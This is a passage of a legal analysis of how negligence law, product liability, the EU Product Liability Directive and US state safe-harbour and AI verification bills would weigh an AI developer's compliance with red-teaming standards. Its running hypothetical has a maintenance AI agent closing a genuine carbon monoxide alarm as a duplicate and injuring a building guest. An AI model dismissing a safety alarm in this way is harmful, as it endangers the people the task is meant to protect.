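Much of the same evidence would therefore be relevant to both the landlord's claim and the guest's: what an alarm test costs, how long it takes, whether anyone knows how to do it well, and whether other developers do it. But the harm weighed against the cost would differ, because the court in a commercial dispute concentrates on the customer's needs, while the jury in the guest's case would have to consider the danger to everyone in the building.

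Suppose the alarm test costs $40,000, and without it the landlord's expected loss in rent and hotel bills from unanswered alarms is $10,000. Refusing the test is then a sensible business decision. But if the expected harm to residents and visitors is $200,000, leaving the test out is careless towards them. If the test cost $300,000, more than all of these losses together, the developer could defend leaving it out against claims from the landlord and from residents and visitors.

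## How courts use industry practice and published standards

A developer that followed a published standard for red-teaming would ask the court to treat its compliance as evidence of due care. Railways, shipowners, electricity companies and doctors have long made similar arguments. American and English courts usually consider such evidence but seldom treat it as conclusive, because a whole trade can be careless in the same way.

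### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

*What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky, 2018) describes two rival rules that early American courts applied to custom, meaning what an industry ordinarily does. Under one, a defendant who followed custom had taken due care, and Pennsylvania's highest court called custom the "unbending test" of negligence. Under the other, the jury should not hear about custom, because the question was what people ought to do. Courts have since replaced both rules with one in between.

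Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known statement of how courts treat industry practice in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 appeal that Whitney abridges for economics students under the same title. In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a harbour of refuge in Delaware around midnight, in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and two of the barges sank off New Jersey. Other tows on the same route had sheltered in the harbour after their masters received weather reports. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only the crews' own radios, which did not work.

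Hand held the two tugs liable even though only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts must ultimately decide what is required. Some precautions, he wrote, are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A suitable radio cost little and gave the barges a great deal of protection.

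That famous passage went further than the case required, since Hand also found that there was no custom about radios, as some tugs had them and some did not. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) instead describes going without a radio as common practice at the time. It cites the case to argue that voluntary documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework may already carry legal weight through negligence law. That conclusion is reasonable, but Hand could point to a shipping line that already equipped its tugs with radios. The guest in the carbon monoxide case could make a similar comparison if one competitor routinely tested its agents for silenced alarms. If no developer did, the guest would have to persuade the jury that all of them were careless.

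### The Hand formula

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand later proposed a way to decide which precautions due care requires. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour after men from a tug adjusted her mooring lines badly. She hit a tanker, whose propeller pierced her hull, and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close enough to save her, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her attendant had left 21 hours earlier and later invented a story to explain his absence.

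The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand thought it fair to require an attendant aboard during working hours because the wartime harbour was crowded and tugs constantly moved barges about. The barge's owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. The court left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night and suggested that custom might control that question, so Hand left some room for ordinary trade practice even under his formula.

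The useful comparison for testing is between the cost of the next piece of work and the harm it would prevent. Suppose a developer has finished its planned red-teaming. Two more weeks would cost $2 million, including the cost of delaying the release, and would cut the chance of a $1 billion loss by 0.5 percentage points. That reduction is worth $5 million (0.005 × $1 billion), so skipping the extra work looks unreasonable, however much the developer has already spent on testing.

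The break-even point is a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. If two more weeks would cut the risk by only 0.1 points, a benefit of $1 million, the developer could reasonably stop. But a developer will rarely know these figures precisely, and the difference between 0.5 and 0.1 points decides the case. It has to estimate how likely the testers are to find a dangerous fault, whether its engineers could repair it, and how much harm the fault would otherwise cause. Written estimates from the time of the decision would at least let the jury judge the decision on more than hindsight.

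Industry custom helps courts estimate B, the burden of taking a precaution. If other developers of similar size run an alarm test before every release, the test is probably affordable, and a defendant would struggle to claim that nobody knew how to do it.

### The Restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements that summarise American common law. Courts often follow them but do not have to. H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, part of an online casebook, quotes section 13 of the Third Restatement of Torts. Under that section, compliance with custom is evidence of due care and a departure from custom that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. New Mexico's model jury instruction, in NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*, applies the same rule to compliance with industry standards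 and codes. Jurors decide how much weight to give custom and, as Kritchevsky notes, may disregard it entirely.

Under the Restatement's commentary, courts should treat a private standard like an industry custom if the evidence shows that the two are equivalent. For example, a developer could hardly call an AI red-teaming standard the custom of the industry if it was published last spring and only three companies follow it.

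A safety code that lacks the force of law might still reach the jury as expert opinion. For much of the twentieth century, most American courts excluded such codes. In 1934 a federal appeals court rejected the National Electrical Safety Code because it merely represented the opinions of its compilers, who could not testify under oath or face cross-examination. In 1964, however, New Jersey's Supreme Court admitted construction safety manuals because they recorded a consensus across a significant part of the industry. Five years later, Washington's Supreme Court let a ladder manufacturer show that it had met a national standard for metal ladders. The judges trusted the standard because a specialised committee with broad membership had published it after thorough research. According to Kritchevsky, commentators now describe such codes as generally admissible.

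The ladder case suggests that a judge might consider who wrote an AI standard, what research they did, and whom they consulted. A judge would have less reason to rely on CREST's specification, since most of its advisers came from security companies.

Defendants occasionally win a case outright by proving that they complied with a private standard. Primerus, a network of law firms, cites *Norris v. Excel Industries*, a 2015 decision in which a federal court in Virginia gave the defendant judgment without a trial because the defendant had proved compliance with an American National Standards Institute standard. A developer's lawyers would cite such decisions, but they could not count on another court ruling the same way.

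Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person is negligent if, without an excuse, they violate a statute designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. The jury need not consider whether the conduct was otherwise reasonable. Most but not all states recognise this rule, known as negligence per se. Under section 15, a person who took reasonable care in trying to comply has an excuse. Obeying a statute, however, is only evidence of care, like following a custom.

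Kritchevsky adds that courts extend negligence per se to private standards that a legislature has ratified. If a state wrote a red-teaming standard into law, a developer that ignored it might automatically be found in breach of its duty of care. A developer that complied would still have to defend its conduct as a whole, unless the legislature also created a presumption in its favour.

Many developers have their own testing policies, and a claimant may want to show that the company broke them. The Restatement's commentary recommends deciding case by case whether the jury should hear this evidence. A company's policy may demand more care than the law does, and it would be unfair to penalize the company for that. But the evidence could be relevant if the claimant relied on the policy when deciding to do business with the company. The guest in the carbon monoxide case had probably never heard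 of the developer, and so could not have relied on its policy.

### *Bolam* and *Bolitho*

English courts defer more to the practices of skilled professions. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant and had not asked staff to hold him down, and medical opinion differed on both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

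The House of Lords qualified this test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital suffered brain damage after his breathing failed and the doctor the nurses had called never came. The hospital accepted that she should have come, but she said she would not have inserted a breathing tube anyway. The case therefore depended partly on whether leaving out the tube would have been negligent, and the expert witnesses disagreed. The Lords held that expert opinion protects a defendant only if it has a logical basis, which requires the experts to have weighed the risks and benefits. The boy's family lost, and the Lords expected judges to reject professional opinion only rarely.

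English judges apply *Bolam* to skilled professions other than medicine, so a developer might argue that a responsible body of red-teamers would have tested its agent in the same way. The lack of consensus among red-teamers would not defeat this argument, because *Bolam* requires only one responsible body of opinion. *Bolitho* could be a bigger problem for the company in the carbon monoxide case. If its experts approved a test plan without considering what would happen when the agent silenced an alarm, a judge could find that they had not weighed the relevant risk.

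American law has a similar exception for medicine, where professional custom traditionally sets the standard of care, but the exception may be narrowing. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a health law casebook chapter, the American Law Institute finalised a Restatement of Medical Malpractice in 2024 that bases the standard on what a reasonable physician would do. Customary practice informs that standard but does not determine it. Red-teamers would struggle to persuade an American court to defer to their profession more than the Institute now defers to doctors.

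### How much compliance proves

The strength of compliance as evidence of care depends on how many careless developers also comply. Suppose a juror thinks a developer is equally likely to have been careful or careless, then learns that it met a standard for red-teaming. If 90% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones meet the standard, careful developers are 1.5 times as likely to comply. The odds that this developer was careful therefore rise from one to one to 1.5 to one, which raises the probability from 50% to only 60%.

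Failing the same standard is much stronger evidence than passing it. Careless developers are four times as likely to fail as careful ones (40% compared with 10%), so a failure lowers the probability that the developer was careful to 20%.

The table compares this easy standard with two harder ones. All the figures are invented.

| Standard | Careful developers that comply | Careless developers that comply | Probability of care after compliance | Probability of care after non-compliance |
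|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Hard for careless developers | 90% | 15% | 86% | 11% |
| Hard for everyone | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

An easy standard helps claimants more than defendants, because failing it hurts a developer's case much more than meeting it helps. But if half of all developers are careful, three-quarters meet the easy standard, so in most lawsuits it would give the defence a small advantage.

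A developer with good evidence of care would prefer a standard that careless developers find hard to meet. If many careful developers also fail to meet it, compliance is still strong evidence of care, but failure is much weaker evidence of carelessness.

The legal scholar Clarence Morris made a similar point about custom in 1942, without using numbers. As Kritchevsky recounts, Morris argued that departing from custom usually proves more than following it. A defendant who took less care than its competitors cannot easily claim that more care was impractical or unknown. Morris distinguished taking less care from merely doing things differently. A developer that replaced a standard test with a better one would technically not comply, but a jury should not count that against it four to one.

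Once compliance became valuable in court, careless developers would have a reason to buy the cheapest test that met the standard, and the 15% in the second row might rise towards 60%. To prevent this, a standard would have to include work that a careless company is unwilling to do, such as looking for the dangers specific to each use of its agent.

### Low standards

Developers who write their own standard have a motive to make it easy. They know which tests their models would fail and would save money by leaving those tests out. If courts then accepted the standard as evidence of due care, developers would in effect be helping to decide lawsuits against them.

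Defenders of private standards can reply that courts do not have to accept a low standard. Hand rejected the practice of nearly every tug company on the coast, and an English judge could reject illogical expert opinion under *Bolitho*. The Restatement's commentary warns that a whole industry may be slow to adopt safety measures, particularly when it has no contract or other consensual relationship with potential victims. The guest in the carbon monoxide case fits that description. A very low standard is also poor evidence of due care, because if every developer meets it, compliance does not distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

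This reply is sound in principle, but it works only if claimants can prove that the standard is too low. Ramakrishnan points out that people injured by AI may struggle to find experts willing to testify for them. Many specialists outside the leading companies used to work for them, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models. The tug case was easier because one line had already installed radios. If every AI developer followed the same weak standard, a claimant would have no such example to show the jury.

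Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a safety precaution used by at least one comparable developer, if the omission plausibly caused the harm. The company's officers and directors would also be personally liable. Such a law would make it risky for developers to agree on a low standard, because one more careful company could expose all the others to penalties. It might also lead developers to discourage one another from trying new precautions, which legislators would have to watch for.

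### Strict product liability

In a strict product liability case, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, and the manufacturer can be liable even if it took care. Evidence that the manufacturer followed industry practice has a more limited use in these cases, as two state supreme courts have explained in different ways. The same limit will apply to AI developers if American courts decide that AI models are products.

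In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (Kruger, 2018), William Kim, who had lost control of his Toyota pickup and driven off an embankment, argued that the truck was defective because electronic stability control was not standard equipment. Toyota showed the jury that no manufacturer then fitted it as standard in pickups, and won. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict. According to the law firm Lewis Brisbois' bulletin, *Daily Blast* (2018), the court held that industry custom may help a jury decide whether a product was as safe as it should have been, given the feasibility and cost of other designs, but is not admissible to show that the manufacturer acted reasonably and so cannot be liable.

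Pennsylvania has a stricter rule, which excludes evidence of compliance with industry and government standards from strict product liability cases. Michael Sullivan was hurt when he fell through a scaffold made by Werner. Werner wanted to show that the scaffold met industry and government safety standards, arguing that an earlier decision had made the reasonableness of a manufacturer's conduct relevant in strict liability (DLA Piper, 2024). *Sullivan v. Werner Co* (Mundy, 2023) rejected that argument and concluded that the evidence remained inadmissible. The trial court had reasoned that such evidence concerns due care and is therefore relevant only to negligence.

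Only three justices joined Mundy's opinion. A fourth agreed with the result but thought the record was inadequate to decide the legal question, according to Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence*. Chief Justice Todd (2023) dissented from the categorical exclusion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*.

In California, the maintenance agent's developer might therefore show the jury an industry standard as evidence of which safeguards were practical, but it could not argue that following the standard excused it. In Pennsylvania, the jury would probably never see the same standard in a strict liability case, though it could in a negligence case.

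The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, so national law still governs those claims.

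The Directive gives claimants a way to obtain test reports. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
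- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. In the carbon monoxide case, the guest would argue that closing a genuine gas alarm as a duplicate was an obvious malfunction. To rebut the presumption, the developer would have to show that the agent was as safe as people are entitled to expect. A report showing only that the testers were diligent would not be enough.

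The development-risk defence lets a developer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. The relevant knowledge is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what this developer knew. A red-team report with no findings would therefore be weak support for the defence if better testers elsewhere knew how to find the fault. If a published standard described a test for silenced alarms, the guest could cite it against the developer as proof that the defect was discoverable.

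Following a voluntary standard is not a defence under the Directive. The closest defence applies when the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, for example if a law forced the developer to design the agent in a dangerous way.

### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan thinks American courts should rely mainly on negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most current AI systems run. Product liability might not apply if a model escaped from a developer's computers before anyone sold it. Vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs, would not cover other careless companies, such as a supplier of bad training data. General strict liability would make developers pay for harm without crediting them for the benefits their models bring to outsiders. Negligence can cover all these situations because it requires reasonable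 care whatever the technology or business arrangement.

Proving that an AI developer breached its duty of care is difficult. A claimant normally needs enough evidence of carelessness for a reasonable jury to find in their favour, or the judge will end the case before it reaches the jury. Getting that evidence may require expensive experts who can explain what better training or testing would have achieved. Under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine, a claimant could reach the jury just by showing that the model had clearly malfunctioned.

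The proposal has precedents. In many states, an obvious malfunction can serve as circumstantial evidence that a product was defective. A related doctrine in negligence law, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness ordinarily causes.

Ramakrishnan offers two possible definitions of a malfunction. Under the first, a model malfunctions when it behaves much like a human agent and does something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. Under the second, it malfunctions when it violates a clear safety expectation of its user or third parties. Both would cover a chatbot that encouraged its user to commit suicide. The carbon monoxide case fits the second definition better, because everyone in the building could expect the agent not to dismiss a gas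 alarm, while nothing it did resembled an intentional wrong.

If a court adopted the doctrine, the developer could not use its red-team report to keep such a case from the jury, even if the testing had complied with a respected standard. The report would still matter at trial, where jurors could decide that the developer had taken due care and that the testers had missed a rare failure. In an ordinary negligence case, the developer might win before trial with a strong report if the guest had no expert to criticise it.

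This would be costly for careful developers, because trials are expensive and juries are unpredictable, and some developers would pay to settle claims they might have won. Ramakrishnan argues for accepting that cost because the developer knows far more than the guest about how it built and tested the agent. The argument is most persuasive when the developer controls nearly all the evidence. It would be weaker if a standard required a detailed test report that independent experts could examine, since the guest would then have a better chance of proving carelessness in the ordinary way.

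## Evidence, presumption and safe harbour

Legislatures can change how much weight a court gives to a developer's compliance with a published standard. Several American states limit the liability of businesses that follow cybersecurity standards, and since 2025 state legislators have debated similar protections for AI developers that submit to outside testing.

### Four legal weights

A legislature has four main options.

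- *Admissible evidence.* The jury hears that the developer complied and decides what that is worth. American courts usually treat standards this way already.
- *Rebuttable presumption.* The court takes it as proved that the developer was careful unless the claimant disproves it.
- *Affirmative defence.* A developer that proves it complied defeats the claim, even if the claimant proves carelessness.
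- *Immunity.* The claimant cannot recover from a protected developer at all, unless the statute makes an exception.

"Safe harbour" is a looser term for any rule that protects those who meet stated conditions, including a rule that only limits damages.

Suppose the developer in the carbon monoxide case followed a red-teaming standard, and the guest has only carelessness left to prove. Suppose also that the developer can prove whatever the table's second column requires and that no exception applies. The guest would normally have to show that carelessness was more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a stricter test with no official figure, so the table uses an assumed 75%.

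| Weight of compliance | What the developer must prove | What the guest must prove | Jury 50% sure of carelessness | Jury 60% sure of carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | Nothing | Carelessness, more likely than not | Developer wins | Guest wins |
| Presumption, ordinary rebuttal | Compliance | Carelessness, more likely than not | Developer wins | Guest wins |
| Presumption, strict rebuttal | Compliance | Carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence | Developer wins | Developer wins |
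| Affirmative defence | Compliance | An exception | Developer wins | Developer wins |
| Immunity | That it qualifies for protection | An exception | Developer wins | Developer wins |

An ordinary presumption of due care would change little, because the guest already has to prove breach and already loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. It would matter more if another rule had moved the burden of proof to the developer, as the more aggressive version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would. The guest would then win when the evidence is evenly balanced, and a presumption of due care would reverse that result. A legislature that adopted both rules would have to specify which one prevails.

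An affirmative defence adds a separate dispute about compliance. The developer has to prove compliance, so if the evidence on that point is even, the defence fails and the guest can still win by showing carelessness. If the developer proves compliance, the guest loses even when the jury is certain that the developer was careless. The defence is therefore most valuable when compliance is easy to prove, for example with a certificate, because it then works much like immunity.

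### Cybersecurity safe harbours

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives businesses an affirmative defence to tort claims alleging that their poor security led to a data breach. To use this defence, a business must have a written cybersecurity programme, comply with it, and show that the programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks are NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, two sets of NIST special publications, the federal FedRAMP rules for cloud services, the Center for Internet Security's controls and the ISO 27000 family. Businesses regulated by certain federal laws, such as the HIPAA rules on health data, can rely on conforming to those laws instead. The payment card industry's standard counts only alongside another framework.

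Other states have chosen different rewards, which the law firm Crowell's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) surveys. The table compares four of them.

| State | In force since | What a complying business gains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | November 2018 | Affirmative defence to tort claims | The programme must suit the business's size, data and resources |
| Utah | May 2021 | Affirmative defence to any state-law claim over its security, its response to a breach or its notice to victims | For claims about response and notice, the business must have followed written procedures |
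| Connecticut | October 2021 | No punitive damages in tort | No protection for gross negligence or wilful or wanton conduct |
| Texas | September 2025 | No exemplary (punitive) damages | Only businesses with fewer than 250 employees |

Utah's law largely copies Ohio's, but its list of frameworks leaves out NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Utah Establishes a Legal Safe Harbor for Companies* (2021). The Utah Code (2021) requires the written programme to be in place at the time of the breach. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that Utah's law also differs by including an exception for businesses that had actual notice of a threat. A similar exception in an AI law would be important, because a red-team report gives the developer notice of every fault it describes.

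The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) sets requirements by business size. A business with fewer than 20 employees needs only simple measures such as password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 employees must meet moderate requirements, including a basic set of the Center for Internet Security's controls, and one with 100 to 249 must conform to a full framework. Texas names the same frameworks as Ohio, adds several more, and accepts "other similar frameworks or standards". CREST's specification describes a single test, while the Texas law requires a whole programme of safeguards, which weakens any argument that the specification falls under that phrase. None of the four states protects a business merely for buying a penetration test.

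Texas and Connecticut let victims recover their actual losses in full. Texas courts award exemplary damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, so the Texas law protects complying businesses when their conduct was worst. Connecticut avoids this by excluding gross negligence, but as a result its law protects businesses from much less.

Web searches found no court decision that applies Ohio's defence, although they can easily miss an unreported ruling. According to Quinn Emanuel, Ohio's legislature expected the law to discourage some claimants from suing and to help courts resolve cases faster. The lack of decisions could mean that the law worked, or that businesses settle rather than try to prove their compliance, which may be hard. An Ohio business has to show that its programme was appropriate given its size, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of better tools. A jury would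 consider much the same things in an ordinary negligence case.

### The Texas and Colorado AI laws

Texas has a separate law on AI, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. It bans some AI systems, such as those developed with the intent to incite self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A defendant is not liable if it discovered its own violation through testing, including adversarial or red-team testing. Without such a rule, a company might avoid looking for violations because its own report could be used as evidence against it.

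Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Developers that met its documentation and disclosure requirements gained a presumption of reasonable care. A company also had an affirmative defence if it found a violation through red-teaming, cured it, and otherwise followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or an equivalent. Requiring a cure makes this rule better than one that rewards discovery alone. Colorado repealed and re-enacted the law in 2026, so a company can rely on these provisions only if the new text repeats them.

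Neither law would have affected the carbon monoxide case. The Texas defence and Colorado's 2024 provisions apply to enforcement by the attorney general, and the guest is suing for negligence.

### California's SB 813

The first version of California's SB 813, in March 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a system was certified when it injured someone, the defendant would have had an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, described this as near total immunity. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but still puts the cars on the road, and a pedestrian dies. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages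 from the company or the developer. In the carbon monoxide case, the guest would have lost against both the developer and the landlord.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer took due care. This version no longer protected companies that merely used a certified system. A claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The guest could probably have done so with expert testimony that competent testers would have checked how the agent handled gas alarms.

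Successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators deleted the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), from January 2026, does not list it among the bill's provisions, although the cost estimate still describes one. TechNet, a trade association that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that the bill lacked clear incentives.

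By July 2026 the bill proposed a new commission to write two levels of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more advanced one for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators later dropped the commission too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

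The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop rules for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. Hiring an IVO is voluntary for developers, and the scheme takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

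The one remaining provision on liability covers lawsuits over harm from AI. In these, an audit performed in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is the lowest of the four legal weights and is close to what American courts already do. Failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability under the law.

The provision could still help a developer slightly. It covers any action alleging harm from an AI system, so a developer might cite it in a strict product liability case, where California otherwise limits the use of industry custom. It also applies to audits that an IVO did not perform. But the provision does not favour either side, and the guest could use the same audit to show that the testers had warned the developer or had never examined the alarms.

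Its scope is also uncertain. The agency must identify existing standards, with advice from working groups, while it develops criteria for choosing IVOs. The law does not clearly require a list of standards for testing AI systems. If the agency never identifies a red-teaming standard, a developer that follows such a standard will have to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence.

### Ohio, Connecticut, Virginia and Congress

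Ohio legislators have proposed much stronger protection. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced in the 2025–2026 session, would create a presumption against liability for personal injury and property damage if a licensed independent verification organization had verified the AI system. The bill does not appear to have become law. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), an October law firm note, lists only Connecticut, Virginia and California as having enacted independent verification laws.

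To rebut the Ohio presumption, a claimant would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant had done at least one of the following, and that this was a proximate cause of the injury:

- engaged in intentional, wilful or reckless misconduct;
- obtained the verification through material misstatements or omissions;
- broken a promise to the IVO or failed to meet a condition of the verification;
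- failed to tell the IVO about new risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards or other required information;
- failed to make a correction that the IVO had prescribed.

The list does not include ordinary carelessness, so if the developer in the carbon monoxide case had never thought about gas alarms, the guest could prove that a careful developer would have and still lose. This is closer to an affirmative defence with exceptions than to a rebuttable presumption, which is the bill's term for it.

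It does limit the protection to risks that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify. A developer whose agent had passed a check for data leaks would have no presumption against the guest. The same limit would be useful in any law on red-teaming, because it stops a developer from using a narrow test as a defence against every kind of claim.

Connecticut's General Assembly passed HB 5222 in May 2026. Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored California's bill, describes it as a multi-year pilot in which the state will approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers that obtain verification will gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. That phrase could mean anything from admissible evidence to a presumption, and the difference would matter a great deal. Fathom is an interested party, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee reported that Fathom hoped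 to become a certifier. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

In April 2026, Governor Abigail Spanberger signed Virginia's law (SB 384 and its companion HB 797), which only instructs a state commission to study IVOs. WilmerHale's count of three states therefore includes one that has not yet set up a verification scheme.

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make outside assessment compulsory for the largest developers. A developer would have to retain a licensed IVO if it had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, a threshold far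 above the harm in the carbon monoxide case.

The bill would enforce these duties with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions no presumption or defence for developers that pass an assessment. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but would preserve generally applicable laws. These probably include negligence law, so people injured by AI could still sue under state law.

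### The case for a presumption

Supporters of a presumption argue that government cannot keep up with AI by itself. In 2025, a group of academics and civil-society experts told California's legislators that AI's future is too hard for traditional agencies to predict, and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government. A legal benefit would give developers a reason to seek out those experts. Without it, a developer might skip outside testing to avoid the expense and the risk of creating documents that claimants could use against it.

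A presumption could also make lawsuits more predictable. Before a trial, neither a developer nor its insurer can know what a jury will think of the developer's testing. A presumption that is easy to rebut would do little to change this, because the claimant might only need to find an expert to overcome it. One that is hard to rebut would be more useful to the developer, but would hurt people with good claims.

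Suppose a developer's systems cause $60 million of harm, but the developer expects to pay only $20 million in damages because many victims never sue. Outside verification would cost $3 million and prevent a tenth of the harm, or $6 million. It would save the developer only $2 million in damages, so the developer would not buy it without some further reward.

A weak presumption that defeats a tenth of the remaining $18 million in claims would save the developer another $1.8 million, enough to make verification worthwhile. Victims would lose $1.8 million in compensation but avoid $6 million of harm. A strong presumption that defeats half of those claims would prevent the same $6 million of harm, but victims would lose $9 million in compensation. These figures are invented, but a legislature that wants to encourage testing should use the weakest protection that persuades developers to do it.

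### The case against

The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought SB 813's original defence would remove the reason to be careful. Certified developers would do only the minimum needed to keep their certificates, and companies using their systems would have a reason not to look for dangers, since only intentional misconduct could make them liable. Ohio's HB 628 partly addresses this concern by withdrawing the presumption from a developer that hides a newly identified risk. This has little effect on a developer that never looks for new risks, so HB 628 also requires IVOs to plan for continuing monitoring.

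A presumption can also make it harder for claimants to get evidence. The developer in the carbon monoxide case holds the test logs, the repair records and the emails about whether to delay the release. If the guest needs strong evidence of specific misconduct to continue the case, a judge might end it before the guest has seen any of these records. A legislature could require a developer to hand over the full report and logs at the start of a lawsuit in exchange for the presumption. HB 628, as introduced, has no such condition.

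Protection tied to a written standard may discourage developers from doing better than the standard requires. In Ohio, a business keeps its cybersecurity defence for up to a year after the publisher of its framework issues a revision, even if the revision was issued because attackers had learned to defeat the old safeguards. A year would be a long delay for AI standards. HB 628 would let an IVO change its technical requirements as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to object. That would keep standards more current, but it would let a lenient IVO relax them before anyone in government had reviewed the change.

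The Judiciary Committee also warned that certifiers could compete for customers by lowering their standards. HB 628 would require the attorney general to revoke an IVO's licence if a system it had verified caused material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, though the attorney general could first let the IVO fix the problem. This would give IVOs a reason to be strict, but one accident is a crude measure of their work, since even a good tester will miss some rare failures. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored, but neither rule would compensate the guest.

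Some opponents doubt that testing needs a legal reward. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent claimants, argued that a developer can already tell a court it met a good standard, and that people harmed under a poor standard should not lose their rights. A coalition including the Children's Advocacy Institute said legislators should instead require AI developers to submit to regulation. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a similar measure, which requires major developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to Fox-Sowell. A mandate gets testing done without reducing anyone's compensation, but it needs a regulator able to enforce it and may cover only the largest companies.

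Opponents of a strong presumption of due care have the better case for now. Red-teamers do not yet agree on what a good test includes, so the presumption would protect developers who followed methods that may turn out to be poor. If legislators still want to reward testing, a limit on punitive damages with Connecticut's exception for gross negligence would do less harm, because the injured guest could still recover the cost of care and lost earnings.

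### What a standard would need

To serve as *admissible evidence*, a standard needs an identifiable author, a date, a described method, and rules for recording what the testers covered and left out. CREST's specification has these for penetration tests. A judge could admit a similar document for AI red-teaming and leave its weaknesses to cross-examination.

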